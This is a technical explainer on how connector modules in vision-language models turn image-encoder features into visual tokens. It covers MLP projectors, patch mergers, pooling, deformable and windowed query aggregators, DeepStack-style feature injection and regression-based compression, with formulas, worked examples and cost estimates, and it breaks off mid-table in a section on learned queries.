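# Connector design in vision-language models and the flow of visual information

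## How an image reaches the language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. Most such models join two existing networks: an image encoder, which turns a picture into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), and a large language model, which continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The encoder's vectors usually differ in length from those the language model accepts, and they come from a different kind of training. A small trained module between the two networks, the connector, converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use. Some researchers call it a projector or an adapter.

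*Building and better understanding vision-language models* (Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues, 2024) traces the practice of building these models from ready-made parts to the Frozen and Flamingo models of 2021 and 2022. Builders do this largely because good encoders and language models are expensive to train, and many are free to download. Some builders feed the image in through extra cross-attention layers inside the language model. Most recent models instead place the connector's output in the input sequence beside the text, which is the arrangement described here.

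### From pixels to visual tokens

LLaVA-1.5, an open model that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, is a convenient example because its design is very simple and many later studies of model internals use it. Its encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels (*Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2024), a version of CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The 14 is the side of one patch in pixels, so a square image 336 pixels wide splits into 336 / 14 = 24 patches per side, or 24 × 24 = 576 patches in all.

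Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 colour values. The encoder produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each patch, called the patch feature. It also exchanges information between patches, so the feature for a patch showing a dog's ear contains some information about the rest of the dog.

The patch features then go to the connector, which in LLaVA-1.5 is a small feed-forward network called an MLP projector. It processes each patch feature separately with the same weights, applying a matrix multiplication, a simple nonlinear function, and a second matrix multiplication. The output for each patch is a vector of 4,096 numbers, the same width as the language model's word vectors. The first LLaVA model, from *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix instead, $H = W \cdot Z$, where $Z$ is the patch features and $H$ is the result. The two matrices in LLaVA-1.5 hold 1,024 × 4,096 + 4,096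 × 4,096 weights, about 21 million, which is roughly 0.3% of the number in a 7-billion-weight language model.

The 576 output vectors are the visual tokens. They occupy positions in the input sequence, as word vectors do. A word vector must be one of the tens of thousands of rows in a fixed table, but a visual token can lie anywhere in the 4,096-dimensional space.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, give a formal definition that covers all the designs. In slightly simpler notation, a connector is a function

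$$C : (\mathbb{R}^{D'})^{N} \to (\mathbb{R}^{D})^{M}, \qquad M \le N$$

from $N$ patch features of width $D'$ to $M$ visual tokens of width $D$. For LLaVA, $N = M = 576$, $D' = 1{,}024$ and $D = 4{,}096$. The model lays the $M$ visual tokens out in a row, joins them to the $T$ text tokens of the prompt, and passes the whole sequence of $M + T$ vectors to the language model. Li and colleagues say only that $M$ is "typically" no larger than $N$, and the caution is right: one of the connectors in Cha, Kang and colleagues' *Honeybee* (2023) can also produce more visual tokens than there are patch features. In practice builders want fewer.

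Training usually has two stages. Cha and colleagues first freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the connector on captioned images, then train the connector and the language model together on questions and instructions. LLaVA-1.5 used a similar process, with 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second. In both stages, the training signal comes from the text the model should have produced. No example specifies what a visual token should look like, so the connector can learn any representation that the language model can use.

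### Inside the language model

The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers of identical design (32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5). At every position in the sequence it keeps one vector, and each layer adds to that vector. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the update for position $i$ at layer $\ell$, leaving out normalization, as

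$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention block and $f$ that of a feed-forward block. Because each layer adds its result to what was there before, researchers call the running sum at a position the residual stream. It starts as the word vector or visual token itself.

Attention is the only part of the language model that moves information between positions, since the feed-forward block works on each position separately. An attention layer multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of other positions, scales the results, and converts them to weights that add up to one. The output for that position is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by one more learned matrix. A layer runs many of these computations in parallel,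 each with its own matrices, and each is called an attention head. Token A "attends to" token B when B's value has a substantial weight in A's sum.

A causal mask limits who can attend to whom. Before the conversion to weights, the model adds a number $M_{pq}$ to the score between position $p$ and position $q$:

$$M_{pq} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } q \le p \\ -\infty & \text{if } q > p \end{cases}$$

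A score of minus infinity becomes a weight of zero, so each position can use information from itself and earlier positions but not from later ones. The image usually comes before the question in the prompt, as Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) point out in *What's in the Image?*, so information can pass from visual tokens to question tokens but not the other way. The vectors at the visual positions are therefore the same at every layer, whether the user asks about the dog or the sofa. The model can select what matters for the question only at the question tokens or later.

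An unembedding matrix turns the last layer's vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token from these scores. It appends that token to the sequence and repeats. Any information from the image that affects the answer must move from the visual positions to the last position through attention in one or more layers.

### Why the number of visual tokens drives cost

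For a single layer, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*, estimate the amount of arithmetic as

$$4nd^2 + 2n^2d + 2ndm$$

with $n$ the number of tokens, $d$ their width and $m$ the inner width of the feed-forward block. The first term covers the four attention matrices, the second the comparison of every token with every other, and the third the feed-forward block. *SwiftVLM* (2026) has $3ndm$ as the last term, which fits feed-forward blocks with three weight matrices instead of two. Percentages of compute saved in different papers are for this reason not always comparable to the last digit.

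At common sequence lengths, compute grows nearly in proportion to the number of tokens, despite the $n^2$ term. That term exceeds the other two combined only when $n$ is greater than $2d + m$, which for a width of 4,096 means well over 8,192 tokens. At 576 tokens, it is about 7% of the first term alone. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly uses a linear estimate, $2P(R + T_0)$, for a language model with $P$ parameters, $R$ visual tokens and $T_0$ text tokens. By that formula, a 7-billion-parameter model uses about 8 trillion operations to process 576 visual tokens and 0.9 trillion to process 64.

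Visual tokens also make up most of the input. They accounted for 64% of it on average in a sample of 1,000 image-text pairs that Chen and colleagues ran through LLaVA-1.5. These tokens continue to add computation after the model has read the prompt. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens, and each new token attends to all of them, so the computation per step grows roughly linearly with the length of the context, according to *Spectral Heat Flow for Conservative Token Condensation in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Cha and colleagues found that the language model accounts for most of the computation and memory. The connector itself uses little by comparison, so its designer can make the system more efficient mainly by reducing the number of visual tokens.

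Doubling the side of the image from 336 to 672 pixels quadruples LLaVA's visual token count, from 576 to 2,304. For video, the count also rises in proportion to the number of frames, as *LearnPrunerV2* (2026) points out.

The number of visual tokens also depends on how the model resizes the image. InternVL and QwenVL, two widely used families of open models, both have a compression ratio of 4, meaning that they turn every four patch features into one visual token. InternVL resizes the image to fit a grid of at most twelve tiles, which it chooses mainly by the image's proportions. Each tile is 448 pixels square and produces 256 visual tokens. QwenVL resizes the whole image to a target number of pixels. When Zhao and colleagues raised the pixel budget from 224 to 2,048, InternVL's token count grew by a median factor of 1.22, and the number of tiles did not change for 70.2% of questions. QwenVL's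 token count grew by factors of 34 to 88. Models with the same compression ratio can therefore give the language model very different amounts of visual input, so anyone comparing connectors has to track the token count separately from the connector's type.

### Two properties of a connector

Cha and colleagues proposed judging connectors by how freely the designer can set the number of visual tokens and how well the connector preserves local detail. A slightly more mechanical version of these two criteria is enough to classify the designs in use.

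The first property is whether the connector reduces the token count. A token-preserving connector outputs one visual token for each patch feature, and a compressing connector outputs fewer. The second is whether each visual token can be traced to a particular patch or region of the image. *Connector-S*, a survey of the field (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), similarly divides compressing connectors into those that merge features by proximity and those that merge them by meaning.

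| Connector | Effect on token count | Place in the image | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP projector | none | one patch per token | LLaVA, 576 to 576 |
| Patch merger | divides it by the block size, often 4 | one block of neighbouring patches per token | Qwen2.5-VL, 576 to 144 |
| Spatial aggregator | reduces it to a number the designer sets | one region per token, sometimes with soft edges | Honeybee's C-Abstractor |
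| Learned-query connector | reduces it to a fixed number of queries | none by design | Idefics2, 576 to 64 |

A patch merger joins the features of a small block of patches, often 2 by 2, and maps them to a single visual token. A spatial aggregator shrinks the grid by pooling (averaging neighbours), convolution or attention restricted to a region. A learned-query connector has an extra set of trained vectors, called learned queries. Each query gathers information from the patch features by cross-attention, meaning attention from one set of vectors to another. It can draw on the entire image, and its output need not correspond to any particular part of the image.

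The properties are independent. A patch merger reduces the number of tokens while preserving their positions in the image, but a connector with 576 learned queries would lose those positions even though the number of tokens stayed the same. A connector's mechanism is also a poor guide to whether it preserves positions. Honeybee's D-Abstractor uses learned queries, but it belongs with the spatial aggregators because each query samples features near its own reference point, and these points start out evenly spaced over the image. The table describes only the connector's wiring. The encoder has already mixed information between patches, so a visual token from the top left corner may carry information about the bottom right.

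### Tools for looking inside

Researchers who study what happens after the connector rely mostly on four methods, two of which are probing and the logit lens. In probing, they train a small classifier on the vectors at some layer and test whether it can recover a property such as an object's colour. If it can, the vectors contain that information, though the model may not use it. The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to a vector from an earlier layer and lists the highest-scoring words.

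The other two methods interfere with the computation. In attention knockout, the experimenter sets the attention mask to minus infinity between chosen positions, say from all visual tokens to all question tokens, and measures how the output changes. A large change indicates that the blocked connection mattered. If the output doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the same information may have reached the answer by another path. The remaining attention weights also still add up to one, so the block changes how much every other token contributes. In causal patching, the experimenter runs the model on two inputs, copies internal activations from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes to match the run they came from.

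### Equal scores and internal processing

Apple's MM1 study reported in 2024 that the type of connector hardly affects benchmark scores once resolution and token count are fixed. Benchmarks record only whether answers are right, so the study does not show whether models with different connectors reach their answers in the same way.

A model's accuracy on a set of questions does not show how much it relies on attention from the text tokens to the visual tokens. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the open model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 100% on two sets of questions about simple shapes, one on the relations between them and one on their location. Without the image, it scored 25% and 24%. Knocking out this attention lowered its score on the relations questions by 10.5 points and did not change its score on the location questions. On another set of relations questions,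 Controlled Images, the same knockout lowered its score by 40.5 points, from 99.5%.

That evidence comes from one model on several tasks, so it proves the general point but doesn't settle anything about connectors. We also need to know whether two models with different connectors and equal scores differ in what their visual tokens contain, how many of those tokens are redundant, or the route by which visual information reaches the answer. Comparing off-the-shelf models is a weak way to find out. LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL have different connectors, but Li and colleagues report that their patch features also differ in width (1,024, 1,152 and 1,280 numbers), and Qwen's developers continued training the image encoder while LLaVA's kept it frozen. Any internal difference between these models could come from the encoder, the language model or the training data as easily as from the connector.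 A matched comparison, in which several models are trained to differ only in the connector, is a cleaner test.

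## Connectors that keep the image grid

Each connector in this section produces visual tokens that belong to a known patch or region of the image. The connectors differ in how many patch features go into one token and how those features are combined.

### One patch, one token

For patch $i$, the first LLaVA model's single matrix, with a bias vector $b$ added, computes

$$v_i = W z_i + b$$

where $z_i$ is the patch feature and $v_i$ the visual token. The matrix has 1,024 × 4,096 = 4,194,304 weights. Cha and colleagues give about the same figure, 4 million, for the linear projector in their experiments, against 105 million for the learned-query connector they compared it with.

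A matrix can rotate and stretch a feature vector, mix its numbers and ignore some of them, but it cannot make one number count only when another is large. Whatever its weights, its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 1,024 dimensions within the 4,096-dimensional space it maps into.

The MLP projector of LLaVA-1.5 puts a nonlinear step between two matrices:

$$v_i = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 z_i + b_1) + b_2$$

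The function $\sigma$ is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. An intermediate value can therefore stay near zero unless two properties of the patch are both present, so the connector can represent combinations that a single matrix cannot. Without GELU, the two layers would be equivalent to the single matrix $W_2 W_1$.

The projector has 21 million weights and only 8,192 biases. The second matrix holds four fifths of the weights, and its size depends on the language model, not the encoder. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the size of the image because the connector applies the same weights to every patch. Cha and colleagues found that a projector with six layers scored slightly lower than one with two.

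### Joining neighbours before the projection

A patch merger keeps the MLP but gives it several patches at once. For a 2 by 2 block, it first lays the four features end to end, in a fixed order, and then applies the two matrices to the long vector:

$$u = [\,z_{\text{top left}};\; z_{\text{top right}};\; z_{\text{bottom left}};\; z_{\text{bottom right}}\,], \qquad v = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 u + b_1) + b_2$$

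The joining step, known as pixel unshuffle, turns a grid of $H \times W$ features of width $d$ into a grid of $H/2 \times W/2$ features of width $4d$. It rearranges the numbers without discarding any, so any loss of information happens in the matrices that follow. Some model descriptions call this step pixel shuffle, which is strictly the name of the reverse operation.

In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, four features of width 1,280 make a vector of 5,120 numbers. The first matrix keeps that width and the second maps it to the language model's 3,584:

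$$5{,}120 \times 5{,}120 + 5{,}120 \times 3{,}584 = 26{,}214{,}400 + 18{,}350{,}080 = 44{,}564{,}480$$

That is about 45 million weights, a little over twice as many as in LLaVA-1.5's projector. The first matrix is so large because joining the features makes its input four times as wide as a single patch feature.

Few papers publish parameter counts for their mergers, but *GroundingPI* (2026), which describes a model for locating objects in images, gives one that we can check in full. The model combines the image encoder of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a Qwen3-4B language model. Its merger takes four features of width 1,024, applies matrices of 4,096 × 4,096 and 4,096 × 2,560 without biases, and normalizes the vectors before and after. The matrices have 27,262,976 weights and the two normalization steps have 4,608, which add up to the 27,267,584 in the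 model's parameter table. This is 0.6% of the model's total of about 4.84 billion parameters. *GroundAnything* (2026) uses a projector of the same shape and size, which turns at most 4,096 patches into 1,024 visual tokens.

A merger's input and output widths also affect what it can keep. LLaVA's projector maps 1,024 numbers to 4,096, so it has more than enough room for everything in the feature. Qwen2.5-VL's merger maps 5,120 numbers to 3,584, and *GroundingPI*'s maps 4,096 to 2,560. These mergers have to drop or blend something unless the four features partly repeat one another, as neighbouring patches of sky or wall probably do.

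### Averaging

Average pooling replaces each block by the mean of its features. With one matrix after it, the connector for a block of $k \times k$ patches is

$$v = W\left(\frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{t=1}^{k^2} z_t\right) + b$$

Gemma 3, an open model family from Google, works this way. As *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes it, the encoder divides an 896-pixel square image into a 64 × 64 grid of patches. Pooling averages the 4,096 features in groups of 16 to produce a 16 × 16 grid, and a linear projection maps the 256 results to the language model's width. Projecting first would give the same result, because the mean of projected vectors is the same as the projection of their mean. Pooling first takes less computation, since the projection is then applied to 256 vectors instead of 4,096.

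To compare averaging with joining, suppose each patch feature is a single number, the patch's brightness, and a block contains four of them in the order top left, top right, bottom left, bottom right. Suppose also that a merger's weights compute three output numbers: the mean, half the difference between the right and left sides, and half the difference between the bottom and the top.

| Block | Four features | Average | Merger output |
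|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical edge | 0, 8, 0, 8 | 4 | 4, 8, 0 |
| Horizontal edge | 0, 0, 8, 8 | 4 | 4, 0, 8 |
| Uniform grey | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Diagonal pattern | 8, 0, 0, 8 | 4 | 4, 0, 0 |

Averaging gives 4 every time, so the language model could not tell these blocks apart. The merger separates the two edges from each other and from the grey block. It still gives the grey block and the diagonal pattern the same outputs, because three outputs cannot hold four independent inputs. A fourth output with weights of ½, −½, −½ and ½ would be 8 for the diagonal pattern and 0 for the rest, making all four blocks distinct.

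A merger can also learn to average its four patches by giving them all the same weights. It can therefore match a pooling connector that has the same layers after it, but needs more weights to do so. At Qwen2.5-VL's widths, pooling followed by one matrix would need 1,280 × 3,584 weights, or about 4.6 million, roughly a tenth of what its merger has. Experiments are needed to determine whether training uses the extra weights to find something better than an average.

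The example exaggerates the damage that pooling does in practice. Real patch features have a thousand or more numbers, and the encoder may use one of them to indicate a vertical edge. If that number is similar in all four patches, the average preserves it. Pooling discards the variation within a block, so how much detail is lost depends on how the encoder stores it. Training the encoder together with the pooling connector gives the encoder a chance to adapt.

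### Convolution and movable sampling points

A 2 by 2 merger always divides the token count by four, whereas the C-Abstractor and D-Abstractor of Cha and colleagues let the builder choose the number of tokens.

The C-Abstractor has three convolutional blocks, a pooling layer and three more convolutional blocks:

$$V = B_2\big(\text{Pool}_{s \times s}(B_1(Z))\big), \qquad M = s^2$$

A convolution computes each output from a small neighbourhood, usually 3 by 3, with weights that depend on each neighbour's position. The blocks come from ResNet, an older image-recognition network, and each adds its result to its input. The pooling layer is "adaptive", meaning that its averaging windows vary to fit the specified output grid. The experiments used 256 patch features, a 16 × 16 grid, and produced 64, 144, 256 or 400 tokens. In the standard implementation, going from 16 columns to 12 gives windows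 two patches wide, some of which overlap. The connector can also produce more tokens than there are patch features, as it does with 400, because the pooling layer can output a grid larger than its input.

The C-Abstractor can reduce the problem shown in the table above because its convolutions come before the pooling. A convolution can detect the vertical edge and store the result in a separate channel, one of the numbers in the feature vector, where averaging preserves it. ResNet blocks scored higher than plain 3 × 3 convolutions in the same position.

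The D-Abstractor has one learned query for each visual token. For a query $z$ with reference point $p$ on the feature map $X$, layer $l$ computes

$$z^{l+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k^{l}\, X(p + \Delta o_k^{l})$$

It works in three steps:

1. Linear layers read the query and produce $K$ offsets $\Delta o_k$ and $K$ weights $A_k$.
2. The connector reads the feature map at the $K$ points that lie at those offsets from $p$.
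3. It adds up what it found, using the weights, and the sum becomes the query for the next layer.

There are six such layers. When a point falls between patches, the connector blends the nearest features. For a point at column 5.25 in row 8, for example, it adds three quarters of the feature at column 5 to one quarter of the feature at column 6. This technique, deformable attention, comes from object detection.

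The D-Abstractor's starting state spreads the queries over the image in two ways. The reference points are evenly spaced, and each query begins as the average of the features in its own region instead of as random numbers. When Cha and colleagues started the points at the centre instead of spacing them evenly, the average score fell from 69.7 to 68.7. Training can move the points afterwards, so a token's link to its region is strong at first but only probable by the end.

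### Queries that read a window

The Spatial Vision Aggregator of *Cambrian-1* (2024), an open model from a study of visual encoders, enforces the link between token and region strictly. Its designers wanted to combine several image encoders whose feature maps differ in size. They lay out an $L \times L$ grid of queries over each map and allow the query at row $i$, column $j$ to read only the matching window. If encoder $k$ has a map of $m_k L \times m_k L$ features, the window is

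$$F_k[\,m_k i : m_k(i+1),\; m_k j : m_k(j+1)\,]$$

and contains $m_k^2$ features. The query then attends to the windows from all $N$ encoders at once:

$$q^{*}_{i,j} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{q_{i,j}\,[k_{i,j,1}, \dots, k_{i,j,N}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{C}}\right)[v_{i,j,1}, \dots, v_{i,j,N}]$$

where $C$ is the vector width, $q_{i,j}$ is a linear function of the query, and the keys and values are linear functions of the features in the windows. Each encoder has its own key and value matrices.

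In one test, *Cambrian-1* reduced CLIP's 576 features to 36 tokens, using a 6 × 6 query grid in which each query reads a 4 × 4 window of 16 features. With a 24 × 24 query grid and two encoders that produce 24 × 24 and 96 × 96 maps, each query would read 1 + 16 = 17 features. With a single encoder and a window of one patch, the softmax gives that patch a weight of one, so the attention step reduces to a linear layer.

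All the queries start as copies of one trained vector, so at first two tokens differ only because their windows contain different things. The connector can gather more than one kind of summary from a window if it uses several groups of queries, each with its own starting vector, and joins their outputs.

The Spatial Vision Aggregator weights patches by their content, while a merger weights them by their order in the window, using weights that stay fixed after training. The aggregator therefore has an advantage when one patch out of sixteen contains the only letter in the window, because the query can give that patch most of the weight. But its formula has no term for position within the window. The vertical and horizontal edges in the earlier table contain the same four features in a different order, so the aggregator would produce identical outputs for them unless the encoder had already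 encoded position in the features.

*Cambrian-1* also repeats the operation inside the language model. At every third layer, the vectors at the visual positions act as queries and attend again to their windows of uncompressed features, so the visual tokens do not have to carry every detail from the start. In a smaller test with two encoders, this repetition raised the average score on text and chart questions from 52.4 to 53.3.

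### How far information can travel in the connector

| Design | Patches that one visual token can draw on |
|---|---|
| Linear layer, MLP projector | Its own patch |
| Patch merger, average pooling | The patches in its block |
| Spatial Vision Aggregator | The patches in its window, for each encoder |
| C-Abstractor | A wide neighbourhood, and the whole image through channel scaling |
| D-Abstractor | Points near its reference point at first, potentially any point after training |

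The linear layer, the MLP projector, the patch merger and average pooling cannot help compare two objects at opposite ends of the picture. If a question requires such a comparison, the encoder must make it before the connector, or the language model must make it afterward. The same is true of the Spatial Vision Aggregator as a connector, but it also reads the image features again inside the language model, where attention may already have mixed the visual tokens.

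The C-Abstractor uses convolutions, but its output tokens can still draw on a wide area of the image. Each ResNet block has one 3 × 3 convolution, which extends a token's reach by one cell in every direction. This reach accumulates over three blocks before the pooling and three after it. With a 16 × 16 input grid and 144 output tokens, a token near the centre can draw on 15 of the 16 columns, and a token in the corner on 9. These are upper limits, and distant patches probably contribute much less than close ones.

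Its blocks also contain a squeeze-and-excitation step, which averages each channel over the entire map, feeds the averages to a small network, and multiplies each channel by the factor the network outputs for it. A large red bus on the left can thus strengthen or weaken a channel everywhere, including on the far right. However, the step transmits only one factor per channel and no information about where the bus is.

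The D-Abstractor's formula does not limit the length of an offset, so a query could learn to attend to distant parts of the image. Whether trained queries do this has to be measured.

### What released models use

Most recent open models use a patch merger. In *Rethinking Sequence Compression with Test-Time Regression*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe joining 2 × 2 blocks of patches and applying a two-layer MLP as widely adopted, citing InternVL3.5, Qwen3-VL, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. They cite Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as models that compress further, with 3 × 3 blocks. They attribute the need for compression to longer inputs and to agents that view one screen after another.

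Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) confirms that the merger has the same design as in Qwen2.5-VL. In the first of four pretraining stages, the team trains only the merger modules, with the encoder and language model frozen, on about 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images. The connector design has changed little since 2023, but it is now trained on much more data. LLaVA-1.5's projector had 558,000 examples for this stage.

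Gemma 4 pools instead of joining. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder with 16-pixel patches and 3 × 3 pooling, and according to Keras' *Gemma4VisionEncoder model*, the documentation of a software version of the encoder, the projection to the language model's width follows the pooling. One visual token therefore covers a square of 48 pixels. The user chooses a maximum of 70, 140, 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens, and the model resizes the image to fit. For an image of $H \times W$ pixels and a maximum of $N_{\max}$ tokens, the scaling factor is

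$$f = \sqrt{\frac{N_{\max} \cdot 48^2}{H \cdot W}}$$

after which the model rounds each side down to a multiple of 48. A picture of 1,000 × 1,500 pixels with a maximum of 280 tokens shrinks to 624 × 960 pixels. The encoder then processes 2,340 patches, and the pooling step turns them into 13 × 20 = 260 visual tokens.

The compression ratio alone is not enough to compare these models, because their patches differ in size. The following table gives the area of the resized image that one visual token covers.

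| Model | Side of a patch (pixels) | Patches per token | Square behind one token (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 14 | 1 | 14 × 14 |
| *GroundingPI* | 14 | 4 | 28 × 28 |
| Gemma 4, models with an encoder | 16 | 9 | 48 × 48 |
| Gemma 3 | 14 | 16 | 56 × 56 |

Gemma 4's performance can also change with the number of image tokens, even when the connector stays the same. When Google DeepMind reduced the 31-billion-parameter model's maximum from 1,120 tokens to 280, its score on InfographicVQA, a test of reading dense graphics, fell from 92.0 to 82.8. Its score on the college-level questions of MMMU Pro fell only from 76.9 to 75.8.

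The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no image encoder. It cuts the picture into squares of 48 × 48 pixels, the same area that a token covers in the other Gemma 4 sizes, and multiplies the 6,912 raw colour values of each square by one matrix. This step has 35 million parameters and replaces an encoder that has 550 million. The model then adds an embedding of the square's coordinates and normalizes the result. The linear layer, the simplest connector, does the entire conversion from pixels to visual tokens, so the language model has to do the work that the encoder does in other models. The model scores 69.1 on MMMU Pro, between the next smaller Gemma 4 (52.6) and the next larger (73.8), both of which have encoders. The comparison is loose because the models also differ in size.

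### Adding image features at several layers

In all the designs so far, apart from *Cambrian-1*'s repeated readings, the image enters the language model once, at the input. *DeepStack* (2024) introduced a way to add more visual information without making the sequence longer. After an early layer of the language model, the model adds further visual features to the vectors that are already at the visual positions:

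$$h_i^{\ell} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell} + u_i^{(\ell)}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at visual position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $u_i^{(\ell)}$ is the extra feature for that position and layer. Text positions receive no extra features. Attention takes the same amount of compute because the number of positions doesn't change.

*Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (Du, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of this design, which differ in what fills the extra slots. The original DeepStack model gives the language model a 336-pixel view of the picture as 576 visual tokens. It then adds features from a 672-pixel view, in four groups of 576, after the first four layers. The 576 positions receive 2,880 vectors in total, all taken from the same CLIP layer and passed through one shared projector.

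Qwen3-VL takes all its visual features from a single view of the image. Its input tokens come from the encoder's final layer, and Qwen Team added features from three intermediate layers to preserve both low-level and high-level visual information. Each intermediate layer has its own merger, so Qwen3-VL has four mergers where Qwen2.5-VL has one. The model adds the extra features after the first three layers of the language model. Granite Vision, IBM's open model, has seven sets of extra features, three from intermediate encoder layers and four from small modules with learned queries.

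Du and colleagues tested which of these inputs the answers depend on. They took 64 photographs and recoloured two objects in each from red to blue, one at a time, which gave them 128 pairs of pictures. They sent the original to one input and the recoloured version to the other, and asked about the object's colour. In the original DeepStack model, 63% of the answers changed when only the later features came from the recoloured version, and 5% changed when only the input tokens did. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL models, changing the input tokens altered 65% to 74% of the answers, and changing the later features altered none. Granite's answers depended slightly more on the later features.

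Qwen3-VL's extra features can still affect its answers. Du and colleagues repeated the conflict with striped shapes, giving the two inputs different orientations. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the later features switched 20% of the answers when the picture at the input was sharp and 81% when it was slightly blurred. Without a conflict, the model answered every question with a blurred input correctly, so its accuracy did not reveal the shift to a different source.

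In another test, the experimenters strongly blurred both inputs, which lowered the scores of the 8- and 32-billion-parameter models by 50 percentage points each. Restoring only the later features to full sharpness recovered 48 points in the larger model and 8 in the smaller one. On ordinary questions about object attributes, the 8-billion-parameter model lost only 0.3 points when they replaced all its later features with zeros.

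The contrast between the original DeepStack model and Qwen3-VL has several possible causes. The models differ in encoder, language model and training data. DeepStack's later features also come from a sharper view with four times as many tokens, which alone may explain why the model relies on them. The two Qwen3-VL models are more alike, since both add features from the same encoder levels at the same layers, but they still differ by 40 points in how well they recover from blur, a gap that could not have been predicted from a diagram of the connector.

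### A merger that solves a regression

A patch merger applies the same weights to every block, no matter how similar its four patches are. Yang and colleagues argue that this lets the background dominate the merged token when three patches show background and one shows a letter. Their alternative, the Test-time Regression compressor, computes new weights for each block from the similarities between its patches.

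It sets up a small regression problem. Each patch feature $x_t$ provides a key $k_t = x_t / \lVert x_t \rVert$, which is the feature scaled to length one, and a target $v_t = a^{\top} x_t$, a single number computed with a trained vector $a$. The merged vector is the $h$ that best reproduces the targets from the keys, with a penalty on large values:

$$h^{*} = \arg\min_{h}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}(k_t^{\top}h - v_t)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}h^{\top} D h$$

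where $D$ is a trained diagonal matrix of penalties. Despite the name, the model's trained parameters do not change at test time. Only $h^{*}$ is new for each block, and it has an exact solution. With the same penalty $\lambda$ for every channel, the solution is

$$h^{*} = K^{\top}\alpha, \qquad \alpha = (KK^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1} v$$

The rows of $K$ are the keys, so $KK^{\top}$ is a table of similarities between patches. This table is only 4 × 4 or 9 × 9, so the solution takes little compute. The merged vector is a weighted sum of the keys, with weights $\alpha$ that account for the similarities.

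Yang and colleagues give an example with three identical patches and a fourth that has nothing in common with them. With $\lambda = 1$ and a target of 1 for every patch, the identical patches each get a weight of ¼ and the different one gets ½. The identical patches together contribute ¾, so the ratio is 3 to 2, where averaging would give 3 to 1. Adding more identical patches never raises their combined contribution above twice that of the different one.

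Yang and colleagues connected Qwen3-VL's image encoder to the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model using either the standard merger or the regression, which passes its result to a two-layer MLP. They trained both versions on the same data, first training the merger alone on LLaVA-1.5's captioned images, then the merger and the language model together on 1.3 million instruction examples. The version of the compressor in the table includes a small convolution that lets the targets depend on neighbouring patches. Scores are averages over ten benchmarks.

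| Block | Standard MLP merger | Regression compressor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 54.93 | 56.03 |
| 3 × 3 | 52.27 | 54.85 |

With 3 × 3 blocks, the regression comes within a tenth of a point of the standard merger with 2 × 2 blocks and uses 55.6% fewer visual tokens. The gains at 3 × 3 are largest where small details matter, at 4.5 points on InfographicVQA and 4.1 on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images. The gains at 2 × 2 are less uniform, and the standard merger scored higher on two of the ten benchmarks.

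These numbers are good evidence that the usual merger can be improved on, at least in a model of this size with about two million training examples. They are weaker evidence for the explanation. When Yang and colleagues gave every patch the same target, so that only the similarities between patches could affect the weights, the average score at 3 × 3 was 53.56, which already achieves half of the full gain. Without the convolution, the compressor ignores the order of the patches in a block, as averaging does, yet it still beat the merger by one point at 2 × 2 and two at 3 × 3. Order within a block, which joining preserves, may therefore matter less for these benchmarks than the brightness example implies. The visual experiments don't include a version that averages the patches and then applies the same MLP. Such a version would show how much of the gain comes from the regression and how much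 from giving the MLP one vector to process instead of four or nine.

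## Connectors built on learned queries

A patch merger assigns each patch to a visual token by its position. With learned queries, the patch's content also affects which tokens it contributes to, because each query gives more weight to some patches than to others.

### Cross-attention from queries to patches

Let $X$ hold the $N$ patch features, one per row, and let $Q$ hold $M$ trained queries of width $c$. Two trained matrices turn the patch features into keys and values, $K = XW_K$ and $V = XW_V$, and the output is

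$$Y = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{c}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^{\top}$ is a table of $M \times N$ scores, one for each pair of query and patch. As in the language model's attention, the softmax turns each row of scores into weights, and each output is the weighted sum of the $N$ values. But the queries here are parameters of the connector, so they start out the same for every picture.

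Suppose, for example, that an image has four patches, each with a single feature, its brightness. The top left patch has a brightness of 8 and the others have 0. With $W_K = \tfrac14$ and $W_V = 1$, the keys are 2, 0, 0, 0 and the values are 8, 0, 0, 0. The connector has two queries, 1 and −1.

| Query | Score of the bright patch | Score of each dark patch | Weight of the bright patch | Weight of each dark patch | Output |
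|---|---|---|---|---|---|
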